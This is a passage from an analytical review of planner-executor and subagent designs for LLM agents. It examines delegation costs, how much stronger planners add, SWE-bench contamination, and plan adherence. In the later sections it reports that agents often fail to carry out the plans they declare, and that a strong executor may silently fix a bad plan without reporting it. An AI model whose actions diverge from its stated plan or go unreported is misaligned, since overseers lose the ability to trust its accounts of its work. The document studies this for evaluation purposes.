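| Choice of tools | 7.80 | Not the best | 6.94 |
| Planning effectiveness | 4.77 | Not the best | 4.63 |

Sompalle concludes that the single agent is better when there are few distractions and the full split is better when there are many. The times only partly support this, because although the full split slowed down least, the single agent was still faster at the highest level of distraction tested. The trend suggests that the full split would eventually overtake it, but nobody tested that. The single agent may have scored higher on quality because it had the details of its earlier actions at hand, but there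 were only 15 tasks and the difference in planning was slight.

Other experiments showed larger benefits. *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave the planner and executor separate contexts and returned only short, structured reports to the planner. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, DeepSeek-V4 scored 66.7% with HyMem and 56.6% with a single growing context. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, HyMem raised its score on the hardest questions from 14% to 30% but lowered it on the easiest from 94% to 90%. HyMem also rewrites its memory as it works, so separate contexts don't account for the whole gain. The weaker Qwen3-32B improved on GAIA but did worse on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because it wrote poorer briefs and reports.

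In *AblateCell* (2026), a study of an agent that reproduces biology experiments from published code, merging the planner and executor lowered the success rate from 88.9% to 65.4% and raised the cost by 55%. In *AutoSFT* (2026), 23% of the lead agent's commands only checked whether a training job had finished. *AutoSFT* moved these jobs into a separate session, and the lead agent then had to compress its context five times instead of ten over 11.5 hours.

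Dividing a task doesn't always improve results. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone solved 76.7% of the tasks. Three existing team methods solved between 67.5% and 71.5% and used 12% to 31% more input tokens. On a set of everyday assistant tasks, the paper's own team method, SAIGE, scored 71.8, compared with 53.6 for the single agent, and used slightly fewer input tokens.

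Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps depend on one another. Some tasks have natural breaks, where the later work needs only one result from the earlier work. They prove that splitting a run at such a break never increases the total context tokens read, provided the whole run is known in advance and nothing compresses the context. Coding tasks have fewer of these breaks, because an edit may depend on many files and earlier test results. This is consistent with Delegent's instruction to hand out searches and test runs, whose results fit in a short report, and to keep editing in one context.

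### When delegation costs more

Delegation has a fixed cost, since the strong model must write a brief and read the report, and the subagent must load its own context. On Delegent's short coding tasks, which took Sol fewer than 25 calls alone, delegation cut the cost only to about 60% of what Sol spent alone, and 11% of the tasks became more expensive. On tasks of more than 200 calls, it cut the cost to about a quarter, and no task became more expensive.

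Failed subtasks quickly reduce the saving. In the 40-step example, if one of the three subtasks failed and the strong model had to do those 10 steps itself, it would read 966,000 tokens instead of 416,000, which is still only 41% of what it would read working alone. If all three failed, it would read 2.67 million tokens, 13% more than without delegation, and the subagents would add their own cost. Retrying a subtask with a cheap model costs little by comparison, unless each attempt returns another report for the strong model to read.

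Long reports are expensive because the strong model rereads them at every later step. If a report arrives at the third of 13 steps, an extra 10,000 tokens in it would add 100,000 tokens of reading. But a report that is too short can also raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool results. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. A subagent's report can have the same effect if it leaves out a line number or an error message that the strong model needs.

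Some models also delegate when there is no need. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 166 office tasks, both alone and with subagents, and marked in advance which tasks called for delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it. Subagents raised its average cost by $4.20 per task and lowered its success rate. Kimi-K3, which delegated on 57 of the 166 tasks, was the only model to save money with subagents. It saved $0.40 per task, and its success rate rose by 10.2 points.

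Better decisions about what to delegate didn't remove the extra cost. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own plan for which subtasks to delegate, it followed the plan closely and succeeded about as often as it did alone, but the tasks it delegated and solved still cost about 3.2 times as much.

A weak orchestrator may be unable to delegate. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored how reliably six models handed work to subagents. The two strongest scored about 0.85 out of 1, while the fast, cheap ones scored 0.42 to 0.45.

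Delegation saves money only if the subagents' work replaces work the strong model would otherwise do. Samway and colleagues accepted higher costs to get better programs from teams. Their all-Sol teams scored higher than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. Sol made about 20 tool calls per task when working alone, while the teams made between 44 and 140. Teams can also check their work less than a single agent does.

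## How much of the gain comes from the plan

Testing an executor with both its own plans and plans from a stronger model separates the benefit of having any plan from the benefit of having a better planner.

Write S(p, e) for the percentage of tasks solved when model p plans and model e executes. Let w stand for the weak model, s for the strong one and 0 for no plan. The distance between the two models working alone then breaks into three parts:

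```
gain from having a planning turn  = S(w, w) − S(0, w)
gain from a stronger planner      = S(s, w) − S(w, w)
gap that remains                  = S(0, s) − S(s, w)
```

The effect of adding a planning turn, the effect of using a stronger planner, and the remaining gap to the stronger model alone can each be negative. In the MATH-500 test by Lee and colleagues, adding a planning turn lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 5.2 points, and using GPT-4o-mini as the planner added 15.4, but the pair still scored 20.8 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

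Many experiments leave out a score that this calculation needs. Biswas and colleagues, for example, never had the small models write their own programs, so no one can tell how much it mattered that Opus wrote them. Rating the plans can't replace running them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a plan's judged quality never correlated with task success more strongly than 0.18.

### The same executor with different planners

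Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured both gains on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They always used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as the executor and the same version of Claude Code as the harness. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's own models, so they built a layer that redirects its calls to any model they choose without changing the harness.

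In the no-plan condition, the executor received the bug report and started work. In the self-plan condition, it first had to write a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code, and then received that plan back with an instruction to follow it. In the external-plan condition, another model wrote the plan instead. The executor had at most 100 turns to carry out the repair in every condition.

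| Who wrote the plan | Tasks solved | Gain over no plan | Gain over self-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 42.8% | | |
| The executor | 48.2% | 5.4 | |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% | 11.4 to 13.2 | 6.0 to 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 15.0 | 9.6 |

Opus has two scores because Thangarajah and colleagues ran it with two settings. One forced Claude Code to use Opus for everything during planning, and the other let it send minor jobs to lighter models such as Haiku. Sonnet scored 57.8% with both settings.

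The planning turn accounts for 5.4 (36%) of the 15.0 points gained with Sonnet's plans, and the better planner accounts for the other 9.6 (64%). With the 480-billion-parameter Qwen model as planner, the gain was 6.4 points. The planning turn again accounts for 5.4 of these, so a planner 16 times the executor's size added only one point, or five tasks out of 500.

The scores support the claim that the two Claude models wrote more useful plans than the two Qwen models, but not Thangarajah and colleagues' broader conclusion that plan quality rises with the planner's capability. The larger Qwen model's plans were not measurably better than the executor's own, and Sonnet's plans beat those of the more capable Opus, perhaps because they suited this executor better.

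The remaining gap is unknown because the experiment didn't include Sonnet working alone. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best scores on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. If Sonnet alone would have solved 75% in this setup, its plans closed 15.0 of the 32.2 points between the two models, or 47%, and left more than half of the gap.

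### What the 15 points include

With 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 9.6-point gain from the better planner is too large to be chance. The 5.4-point gain from the planning turn is less certain, and other results in the same study suggest it is unusually high. The same executor gained only 1.4 points from writing its own plan in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, which are both open-source harnesses. Two other models of about the same size gained between 1.8 and 2.4 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. All seven comparisons were positive, so the planning turn probably does help, but the typical gain is probably closer to 2 points than 5. Thangarajah and colleagues tested external plans only in Claude Code, so Sonnet's plans might also add less in other harnesses.

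The planning phase also gave the model up to 500 more turns with the code, five times the limit for the repair itself. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that the planner made no changes to the code, so these turns were for exploration, not extra repair attempts. But exploring the code is a large part of repairing it. In the runs that Bai and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 30% of its steps on exploration. An executor without a plan has to fit that work into its 100 turns.

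In the invoice example, a planner that had read only the bug report could write "find the function in the export module that writes the invoice date". A planner that had searched the code could name the function and add that the tax report reads the same stored time. Both are plans, but the second also contains facts that the executor would otherwise have to find and might miss.

The self-plan had the same 500-turn limit, so extra time alone can't explain why Sonnet's plans were 9.6 points better. Sonnet may have been better at searching the code, diagnosing the bug or writing instructions, and the experiment measures all three together. Giving the executor only a list of the files and functions that Sonnet found relevant would help separate them. If that list raised the score nearly as much as the full plan, most of the gain would have come from the search.

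### Remembered fixes

A planner may also be able to give the answer without looking at the code, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects and its training data may include both the bug report and the fix. This problem, called contamination, is part of the reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Every model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for at least some tasks. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which was also a planner in DCAS. When asked about a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, it named the right file and function and quoted a code comment word for word.

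If a planner has memorized a repair, it can describe the repair in a plan for an executor that hasn't. The planner's memory would then appear to be a benefit of planning. The executor's own memory matters less, because it would also raise the executor's score without a plan.

Flaws in the benchmark's tests make such memories more valuable. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests require a detail that isn't in the bug report. For one repair to the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A planner that remembered the original repair could put that name in the plan, but one working only from the report would have no reason to choose it, so an otherwise correct repair could fail.

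The executor solved 48 more tasks with Sonnet's plans than with its own plans. The 82 flawed tasks could account for the whole difference, but only if Sonnet remembered the key details of most of them. OpenAI didn't test Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't report how often models recalled repairs overall. The lower scores with Opus's plans are weak evidence against memory as the main cause, since Opus would probably remember at least as much as Sonnet. Contamination may well have inflated the 9.6-point gain, but no one has measured by how much.

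Repeating the experiment on tasks that no planner could have seen would settle the question. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Broken tasks are a smaller problem than contamination for comparing planners, because a task that no one can pass shrinks the differences between planners without favouring any of them.

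### The same calculation for computer use

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* reports scores that allow a similar calculation for browser and desktop tasks. A manager model divides each task into subtasks, and up to four copies of Qwen3.6-27B carry them out on separate virtual machines. The study compared one copy of Qwen working alone, a team managed by Qwen, and a team managed by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen as manager | Opus as manager | Gain from having a manager | Further gain from Opus |
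|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 web tasks) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| WebTailBench-v2 (609 web tasks) | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Odysseys (200 long web tasks) | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 23.5 | 2.0 |

On the first three benchmarks, most of the gain came from using a stronger manager, though differences of one or two points could be chance. On Odysseys, 92% of the gain came from having any manager, and the system solved only four more tasks with Opus as manager than with Qwen. Users with long tasks of this kind could get nearly all the benefit without paying for a stronger manager.

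But besides having a plan, the team could work in parallel, retry failed subtasks and change the plan along the way. On Odysseys, the single agent's median time was 162 minutes and the limit was three hours, so many of its runs may have timed out. Some of the 23.5-point gain probably comes from working faster.

### Swapping both models

Holding the executor fixed shows what a better planner adds for that executor. To compare the importance of the two roles, an experiment has to vary both. Dong and colleagues did this in PEAR, which includes 84 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks alongside its attacks. One task, for example, is to find the Slack channel with the most users and post a message there. They ran each pair of models five times. For three pairs, they tested all four ways to fill the roles:

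| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Stronger plans, weaker executes | Weaker plans, stronger executes | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

The planner's measured contribution often depends on which role is upgraded first. In the Gemini scores, replacing 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash in both roles adds 34.8 points. Upgrading the planner first adds 11.2 points, and upgrading the executor then adds 23.5. Upgrading the executor first adds 4.2 points, and upgrading the planner then adds 30.6. The planner therefore accounts for 32% of the gain if it is upgraded first and 88% if it is upgraded second.

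The difference between the two figures for the planner is the interaction between the roles:

```
interaction = S(s, s) − S(s, w) − S(w, s) + S(w, w)
            = 64.4 − 40.8 − 33.8 + 29.6
            = 19.4
```

About 19 points appear only when both models are strong, because a good plan and a good executor each add more when paired with the other. The gain credited to each model therefore depends on which is swapped first. One convention is to average over both orders, which would credit the planner with 20.9 points and the executor with 13.9. In a planner-executor split, though, the executor stays weak, so the relevant figure is the 11.2 points from swapping only the planner.

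The planner matters more, regardless of the order, if S(s, w), the score with the stronger model as planner, is higher than S(w, s), the score with the stronger model as executor. It was higher by 23 points for the GPT pair and by 7 for the Gemini pair. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor.

The DeepSeek pair doesn't fit that conclusion. Its score was 3 points higher with the stronger model as executor, and all four scores were within 4 points of one another, which is little more than the variation between runs. Other pairs break the pattern in different ways:

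- With GPT-5 as planner, the smallest executor did best. GPT-5-nano scored 72.3%, GPT-5-mini 69.4% and GPT-5 itself 68.1%.
- With Claude Sonnet 4 as executor, Claude Opus 4.1's plans led to a score of 80.6%, while Sonnet's own led to 84.9%.
- With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, changing the executor from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash lowered the score by 20 points. A strong planner didn't make up for a weak executor.

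The evidence that the planner matters comes from two poor planners, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Once the planner was adequate, a better one sometimes barely raised the score. With GPT-5-nano as the executor, the score was 71.8% when GPT-5-mini planned and 72.3% when GPT-5 planned.

PEAR's planner can also replan after each round, so a weak planner can make a new mistake each time. In a separate test with more rounds per task, GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor scored 75.1% when neither model had a memory of earlier rounds, 85.8% when only the planner had one, and 86.6% when both did. Part of the planner's contribution in PEAR therefore comes from keeping track of the work, which a planner that only writes a plan at the start doesn't do.

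The newer tests in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* also show a larger gain from a stronger planner than from a stronger executor, although they use only 36 desktop tasks. With Qwen3.5-4B as the executor, the system solved 12 tasks when GPT-5.4-mini was the planner and 21 when Opus 4.6 was. Keeping Opus as the planner and replacing the 4B executor with Qwen3.6-27B added only three more. This planner, too, sees results and revises the plan.

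### Tasks on which the executor matters more

*Divide-or-Conquer?*, an older paper by Wu and colleagues, found the opposite of PEAR. In its experiment, one model broke each question into subquestions and another answered them. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and the much weaker Vicuna-13B. The questions came from GSM8K, DROP (which tests reading and counting) and Bamboogle (whose questions combine two facts). Scores are out of 100.

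| Question set | GPT in both roles | GPT plans, Vicuna answers | Vicuna plans, GPT answers | Vicuna in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.1 | 28.1 | 62.9 | 28.5 |
| DROP | 55.7 | 21.3 | 47.1 | 20.9 |
| Bamboogle | 54.4 | 32.8 | 48.8 | 29.6 |

Compared with using GPT in both roles, using Vicuna as the executor lowered scores by 22 to 37 points, while using it as the planner lowered them by 2 to 9. On GSM8K, Vicuna did no better with GPT's subquestions than with its own. Wu and colleagues suggest that Vicuna made too many mistakes in its answers to benefit from a better breakdown of the problem.

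Planning was also easier to teach than answering. After training on GPT's subquestions, Vicuna planned about as well as GPT, scoring 67.0, 55.2 and 52.0 when GPT did the answering. Training Vicuna on GPT's answers worked much less well. It then scored 49.0 on GSM8K as executor, still 16 points behind GPT, and its DROP score fell to 13.4, lower than before the training. The planning skill also carried over to other questions. A Vicuna trained to plan on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP with GPT answering.

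The two sets of results are compatible because a weak model does the most harm in the role that makes the difficult decisions, and that role differs between them. Splitting a GSM8K problem into subquestions mostly takes careful reading, and the executor does the arithmetic. In PEAR, many of the executor's steps are single tool calls, such as listing the Slack channels or sending a message, while the planner has to work out which calls the request needs and in what order.

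The experiments also differ in purpose, since PEAR compares models as they are, while Wu and colleagues mainly asked which skill a small model can learn. A skill can matter a great deal and still be easy to teach. On DROP, using subquestions from untrained Vicuna instead of GPT lowered the score by 8.6 points, and training recovered 8.1 of those points.

Both models in that experiment date from 2023, and small models have since become far better at school arithmetic, so the 37-point loss on GSM8K is out of date. But execution is also the bottleneck on some tasks in newer tests. *SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 371 questions about tables in research papers, each with a correct plan written by hand. The plans list the values to look up, the calculations to do and the conditions to check. They average about ten instructions, and the longest has 27.

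Giving a model a correct plan written by a person removes the planner's errors, so it tests how much a better plan can help. These plans helped only a little. Models still made mistakes while carrying out long chains of lookups and calculations, and having to follow a rigid plan disrupted some general-purpose models' own reasoning. A stronger planner therefore can't improve results much on questions like these.

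*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) kept the plans fixed and changed only the executor. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded between 44% and 68% of the time, depending on the planner and the format of the plan. With the same plans, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about 95% of the time, a gain of 27 to 52 percentage points. A model as strong as Sonnet 5 might have done equally well without the plans, so its score is not evidence that the plans were good.

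*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as planners and three as executors, in every combination. It used 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, all chosen because five models without a separate planner had failed them in all 25 attempts. The planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the starting page, wrote one plan and took no further part. Each pair attempted every task five times with each of four plan formats.

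Zambrano and colleagues report how many tasks each pair solved at least once and how consistently it solved them. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary success rate, which the table below averages over the four formats:

| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini executes | Qwen2.5-VL-72B executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
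| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The choice of executor mattered far more than the choice of planner. Gemini was the best executor with every planner, and its average success rate across the three planners was nearly twice that of either other executor. The planners' average success rates across the three executors differed by at most 0.3 points.

Zambrano and colleagues emphasize that pairs of different models generally solved more tasks at least once than a single model in both roles. But the mixed pairs were less consistent, so their average success rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for the same-model pairs. All these rates are very low and depend on a small number of tasks. None of the three models was far stronger than the others, so we can't infer much from these pairings about what a much better planner could add.

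### What the planner gets to see

On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet's plans added 15.0 points, but a single early consultation in ARIA added only 6.0. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. ARIA's orchestrator already makes plans, so its gain should be compared with the 9.6 points that Sonnet's plans added over self-plans. Sowietzki and colleagues used only 50 of the benchmark's tasks, so the difference between 6.0 and 9.6 may be noise.

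If the difference is real, exploration could explain it. ARIA's advisor can't run tools, so at the first contact point it has little information beyond the task description, whereas the planners in DCAS could search the code before writing their plans.

Some results from *Multi-Agent Computer Use* fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-4B solved nine of the 36 desktop tasks alone, and ten with a fixed plan that Opus wrote from the task and a screenshot. It solved 17 when Opus could revise the plan as results came in, and 21 when Opus was allowed more revisions. Nearly all of the gain came when Opus could respond to results. But Opus could also use the revisions to add subtasks and retries, so better information was not the only change.

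The grid results are also consistent with the exploration hypothesis. The planner mattered a lot for two of the three pairs in PEAR, where it saw every result, and hardly at all in the WebArena test, where it saw one screenshot. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that exploration explains the difference.

A direct test would use the same planner, executor and set of new coding tasks in four conditions. In the first, the planner would read only the bug report. In the second, it would explore the code before planning. In the third, it would explore the code but give the executor only its findings, with no steps to follow. In the fourth, the executor would get enough extra turns to match the planner's exploration. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

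The result would affect how much a split can save, because having a strong model read the code can cost far more than having it write the plan. If the strong model needs the facts but doesn't have to find them itself, a cheap model could search the code first, as the small models in Delegent did, and the strong model could plan from its report. If much of the benefit comes from the strong model's skill at searching, this would save money but reduce accuracy.

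## Whether the executor carries out the plan

A stronger planner improves the result only if the executor uses the plan. In the DCAS experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues put the plan in the executor's prompt and asked the executor to follow it. A prompt can't enforce a plan, so an executor can stop following it partway through the job.

A planned task can therefore fail in three ways, which call for different repairs:

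| Failure | Example from the invoice repair | Does the action log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad plan followed | The plan is to subtract a day for customers in California. The executor does so, and invoices issued at noon now carry the wrong date. | No, because the log matches the plan |
| A good plan ignored | The executor changes the date code but never writes the Los Angeles test. | Yes, because a step is missing |
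| A good plan followed badly | The executor converts to Los Angeles time by always subtracting eight hours. In summer the difference is seven. | Only if someone reads the code |

With the last mistake, summer invoices issued between midnight and 1 a.m. get the previous day's date, but the planned test, at 02:00 UTC, would still pass.

One way to tell a bad plan from bad execution is to give the same plan to a stronger executor. *Plan-and-Patch* ran this test with executors that had to carry out the planned actions in order, one per call. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded far more often than Qwen3-8B under the same instructions, so many of Qwen's failures probably came from its execution. The test isn't conclusive, because a strong executor may repair a bad plan without reporting it. Detecting whether an executor ignored the plan requires comparing the plan with what the executor did.

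### Declared plans and executed plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* made that comparison with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model executed its own plans, so the study isolates whether a model follows its plan but does not test the effect of a stronger planner.

The study compared three setups. In the plain loop, the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, with no separate plan. In the generic plan-then-act setup, the model first writes a plan, which then sits in the prompt of the same loop. In the routed setup, the model only names one of four planning modes, and a fixed lookup table (the router) starts a program built for that mode:

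| Mode | What its executor does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes a complete plan and carries out the steps in order, without revising them |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, looks at the result and may revise the rest |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals, hands them to workers and combines their output |
| Search | Writes up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a judge model pick the best attempt |

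In the generic setup, a rule-based checker tested whether the log contained every actionable step of the plan in the declared order. Extra actions between steps didn't count against the agent. Runs passed this check 22% to 27% of the time on ALFWorld, depending on the model, and 12% to 25% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. Pass rates were higher on two sets of web tasks, at 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 42% to 68% on WebArena.

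Long plans passed least often. With DeepSeek on Mind2Web, 39% of plans with four or five steps passed, but only 10% of those with eight to ten did. Some of that drop is expected because a plan passes only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 41% of four-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans, even if it were no worse at the later steps.

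The checker is also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and after correction for chance, the checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The low percentages are good evidence that agents often stray from their plans, but they don't show exactly how often.

### How much the matching executors helped

The study ran every mode on every task, whichever mode the model would have chosen. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

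| Setup | DeepSeek, ALFWorld | DeepSeek, SWE-bench | Qwen, ALFWorld | Qwen, SWE-bench | Gemma, ALFWorld | Gemma, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 44.0 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Generic plan-then-act | 48.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 15.3 | 12.6 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 55.0 | 30.3 | 51.5 | 24.7 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 55.0 | 17.0 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 71.4 | 33.0 | 60.0 | 29.0 |
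| Search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 79.6 | 29.6 | 49.5 | 21.1 |
| Mode the model chose | 72.1 | 41.5 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 56.0 | 25.7 |

The study's two headline gains are both for DeepSeek. Compared with the generic setup, its success rate nearly doubled on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, and rose by 8 points on SWE-bench, to 44%. Those runs used the single best mode for every task in a benchmark, which was Search on ALFWorld and Hierarchical on SWE-bench. When DeepSeek chose the mode itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench.

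The setups used the same model, tasks, tools, sampling settings and limit of 24 actions per attempt, but they differed in the total amount of work. Search made about 3.3 attempts per ALFWorld task, and both Search and Hierarchical generally used more tokens than the other setups.

Predefined comes closest to testing only whether the executor follows the plan, because its executor follows the written steps and never replans. Compared with the generic setup, it raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench. Most of DeepSeek's headline gain therefore came from breaking the task up or trying several plans rather than from following one. Qwen gained 1 point on ALFWorld and 8 on SWE-bench. Gemma gained 36 and 12 points, but it solved so few ALFWorld tasks in the plain loop that it may have had trouble with the loop itself.

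An executor can also follow a plan's order without finishing the plan. In the one SWE-bench run that the study analyzed for this, DeepSeek's Hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 units of work, of which the executor completed two. Hierarchical still solved more of these tasks than any other mode, so its usefulness there didn't come from the agent carrying out the whole plan.

### Extra attempts and the apparent room for improvement

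Since Search makes several attempts, the study also gave the plain loop three attempts and used the same judge to choose among them. DeepSeek then solved 52.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. Its score rose to 60.0% if a task counted as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, still far below Search's 91.8%. So repetition doesn't explain Search's lead on ALFWorld. But on SWE-bench, three plain attempts with a judge scored 41.0%, slightly more than Search.

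Repetition matters more for the claim that agents could do much better still by picking the right mode for each task. DeepSeek would have solved 55.2% of the SWE-bench tasks instead of 44.2% if it had used a mode that worked whenever there was one, but the 55.2% includes every task solved in any of four attempts. If every mode solved a certain task half the time, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 94%, even though the choice of mode made no difference.

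A fair comparison for the perfect chooser is several attempts in the same mode. Running Hierarchical three times and counting any success gave 53.8%, which cuts the perfect chooser's advantage from 11 points to 1.4. On ALFWorld, three runs of Search reached 97.8%, more than the perfect chooser's 95.3%. The models also showed no skill at choosing. Shuffling each model's choices among the tasks changed the expected success rate by at most 2.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A developer would do better to pick one mode for each kind of task and spend any remaining budget on retries, if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

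### 16,991 runs with a standard plan

To motivate their work on planning, Thangarajah and colleagues cite a larger study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), as showing that plan quality and adherence are "the primary drivers" of success. The study's results are more mixed than that.

Liu and colleagues analyzed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, nearly all on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's standard instructions gave it the same plan for every task: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study also tried seven variations, such as removing a phase or leaving out the plan altogether.

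Their compliance score combines three measures:

```
coverage   = planned phases that occurred / planned phases
order      = most phases that first occurred in planned order / planned phases
fidelity   = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase)
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

One run found the code, patched it and submitted the patch without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63. A run that skips half the plan thus still gets a respectable-looking score, which is worth remembering when reading the results for the standard plan:

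| Model | Tasks solved | Compliance when solved | Compliance when unsolved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference in compliance at least this large if compliance and success were unrelated. The link is statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, where the differences are just 0.02 and 0.04. With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant than the successful ones. Following the plan may matter, but these figures don't show that it is a primary driver of success.

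### What a correlation across runs can show

Even if successful runs tend to follow the plan more closely, that correlation doesn't establish that following the plan made them succeed.

Task difficulty can affect both compliance with the plan and success. Liu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 mini often skips reproducing easy bugs and follows the plan more closely on harder ones, which would raise the average compliance of failed runs. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because failed runs were also more compliant than successful ones among the easy tasks alone (0.81 compared with 0.75) and among the medium ones (0.78 compared with 0.74). On the hard tasks, successful runs were more compliant (0.83 compared with 0.68).

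An agent can also follow more of the plan because its work is going well. One that finds the bug quickly has time to reach the validation phase, while one that gets stuck may run out of steps before validating anything.

Comparing different runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which makes this comparison possible. But the agents that follow plans best may also be the best programmers, so it remains uncertain whether following the plan caused a run to succeed. Changing the plan and observing how the results change is more reliable.

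When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the success rate of all four models fell. The drop was particularly large for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't keep to it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, but compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3, which again suggests that the compliance score doesn't capture everything a plan does. Reminders are easy to add, and this is decent evidence that they're worth trying.

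The paper also concludes that a bad plan does more harm than no plan, but the evidence is uneven. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's results collapsed, but largely because it began writing its tool calls in the wrong format. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the only change was a request to summarize the work at the end. This suggests that the collapse had more to do with DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity to prompt changes than with the quality of the plans.

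### Matching a plan without using it

Even a log that matches the plan perfectly doesn't prove that the executor used the plan. Without any plan, Devstral-small still mostly found the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch, a routine it had presumably learned in training.

A better test is to change the plan and check whether the behaviour changes too. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) did this with a robot whose planner supplies target positions to the model that controls its movements. Erasing every target caused no drop in task success, so the robot had not been relying on them. A similar test for a coding agent could change a harmless detail of the plan, such as the name of the new test, and check whether the changed name appears in the code.

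### What approving a plan covers

Many agents show their plan to a person before they start. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which describes a planning feature for an agent in Microsoft Excel, gives the usual reasons: users keep control, see what the agent intends to change and can catch wrong assumptions early. A billing specialist who read "subtract a day for customers in California" would probably object, and no code would have to change. Reviewing the plan beforehand can catch a bad plan, but it does much less to stop the executor from ignoring a good one or carrying it out badly.

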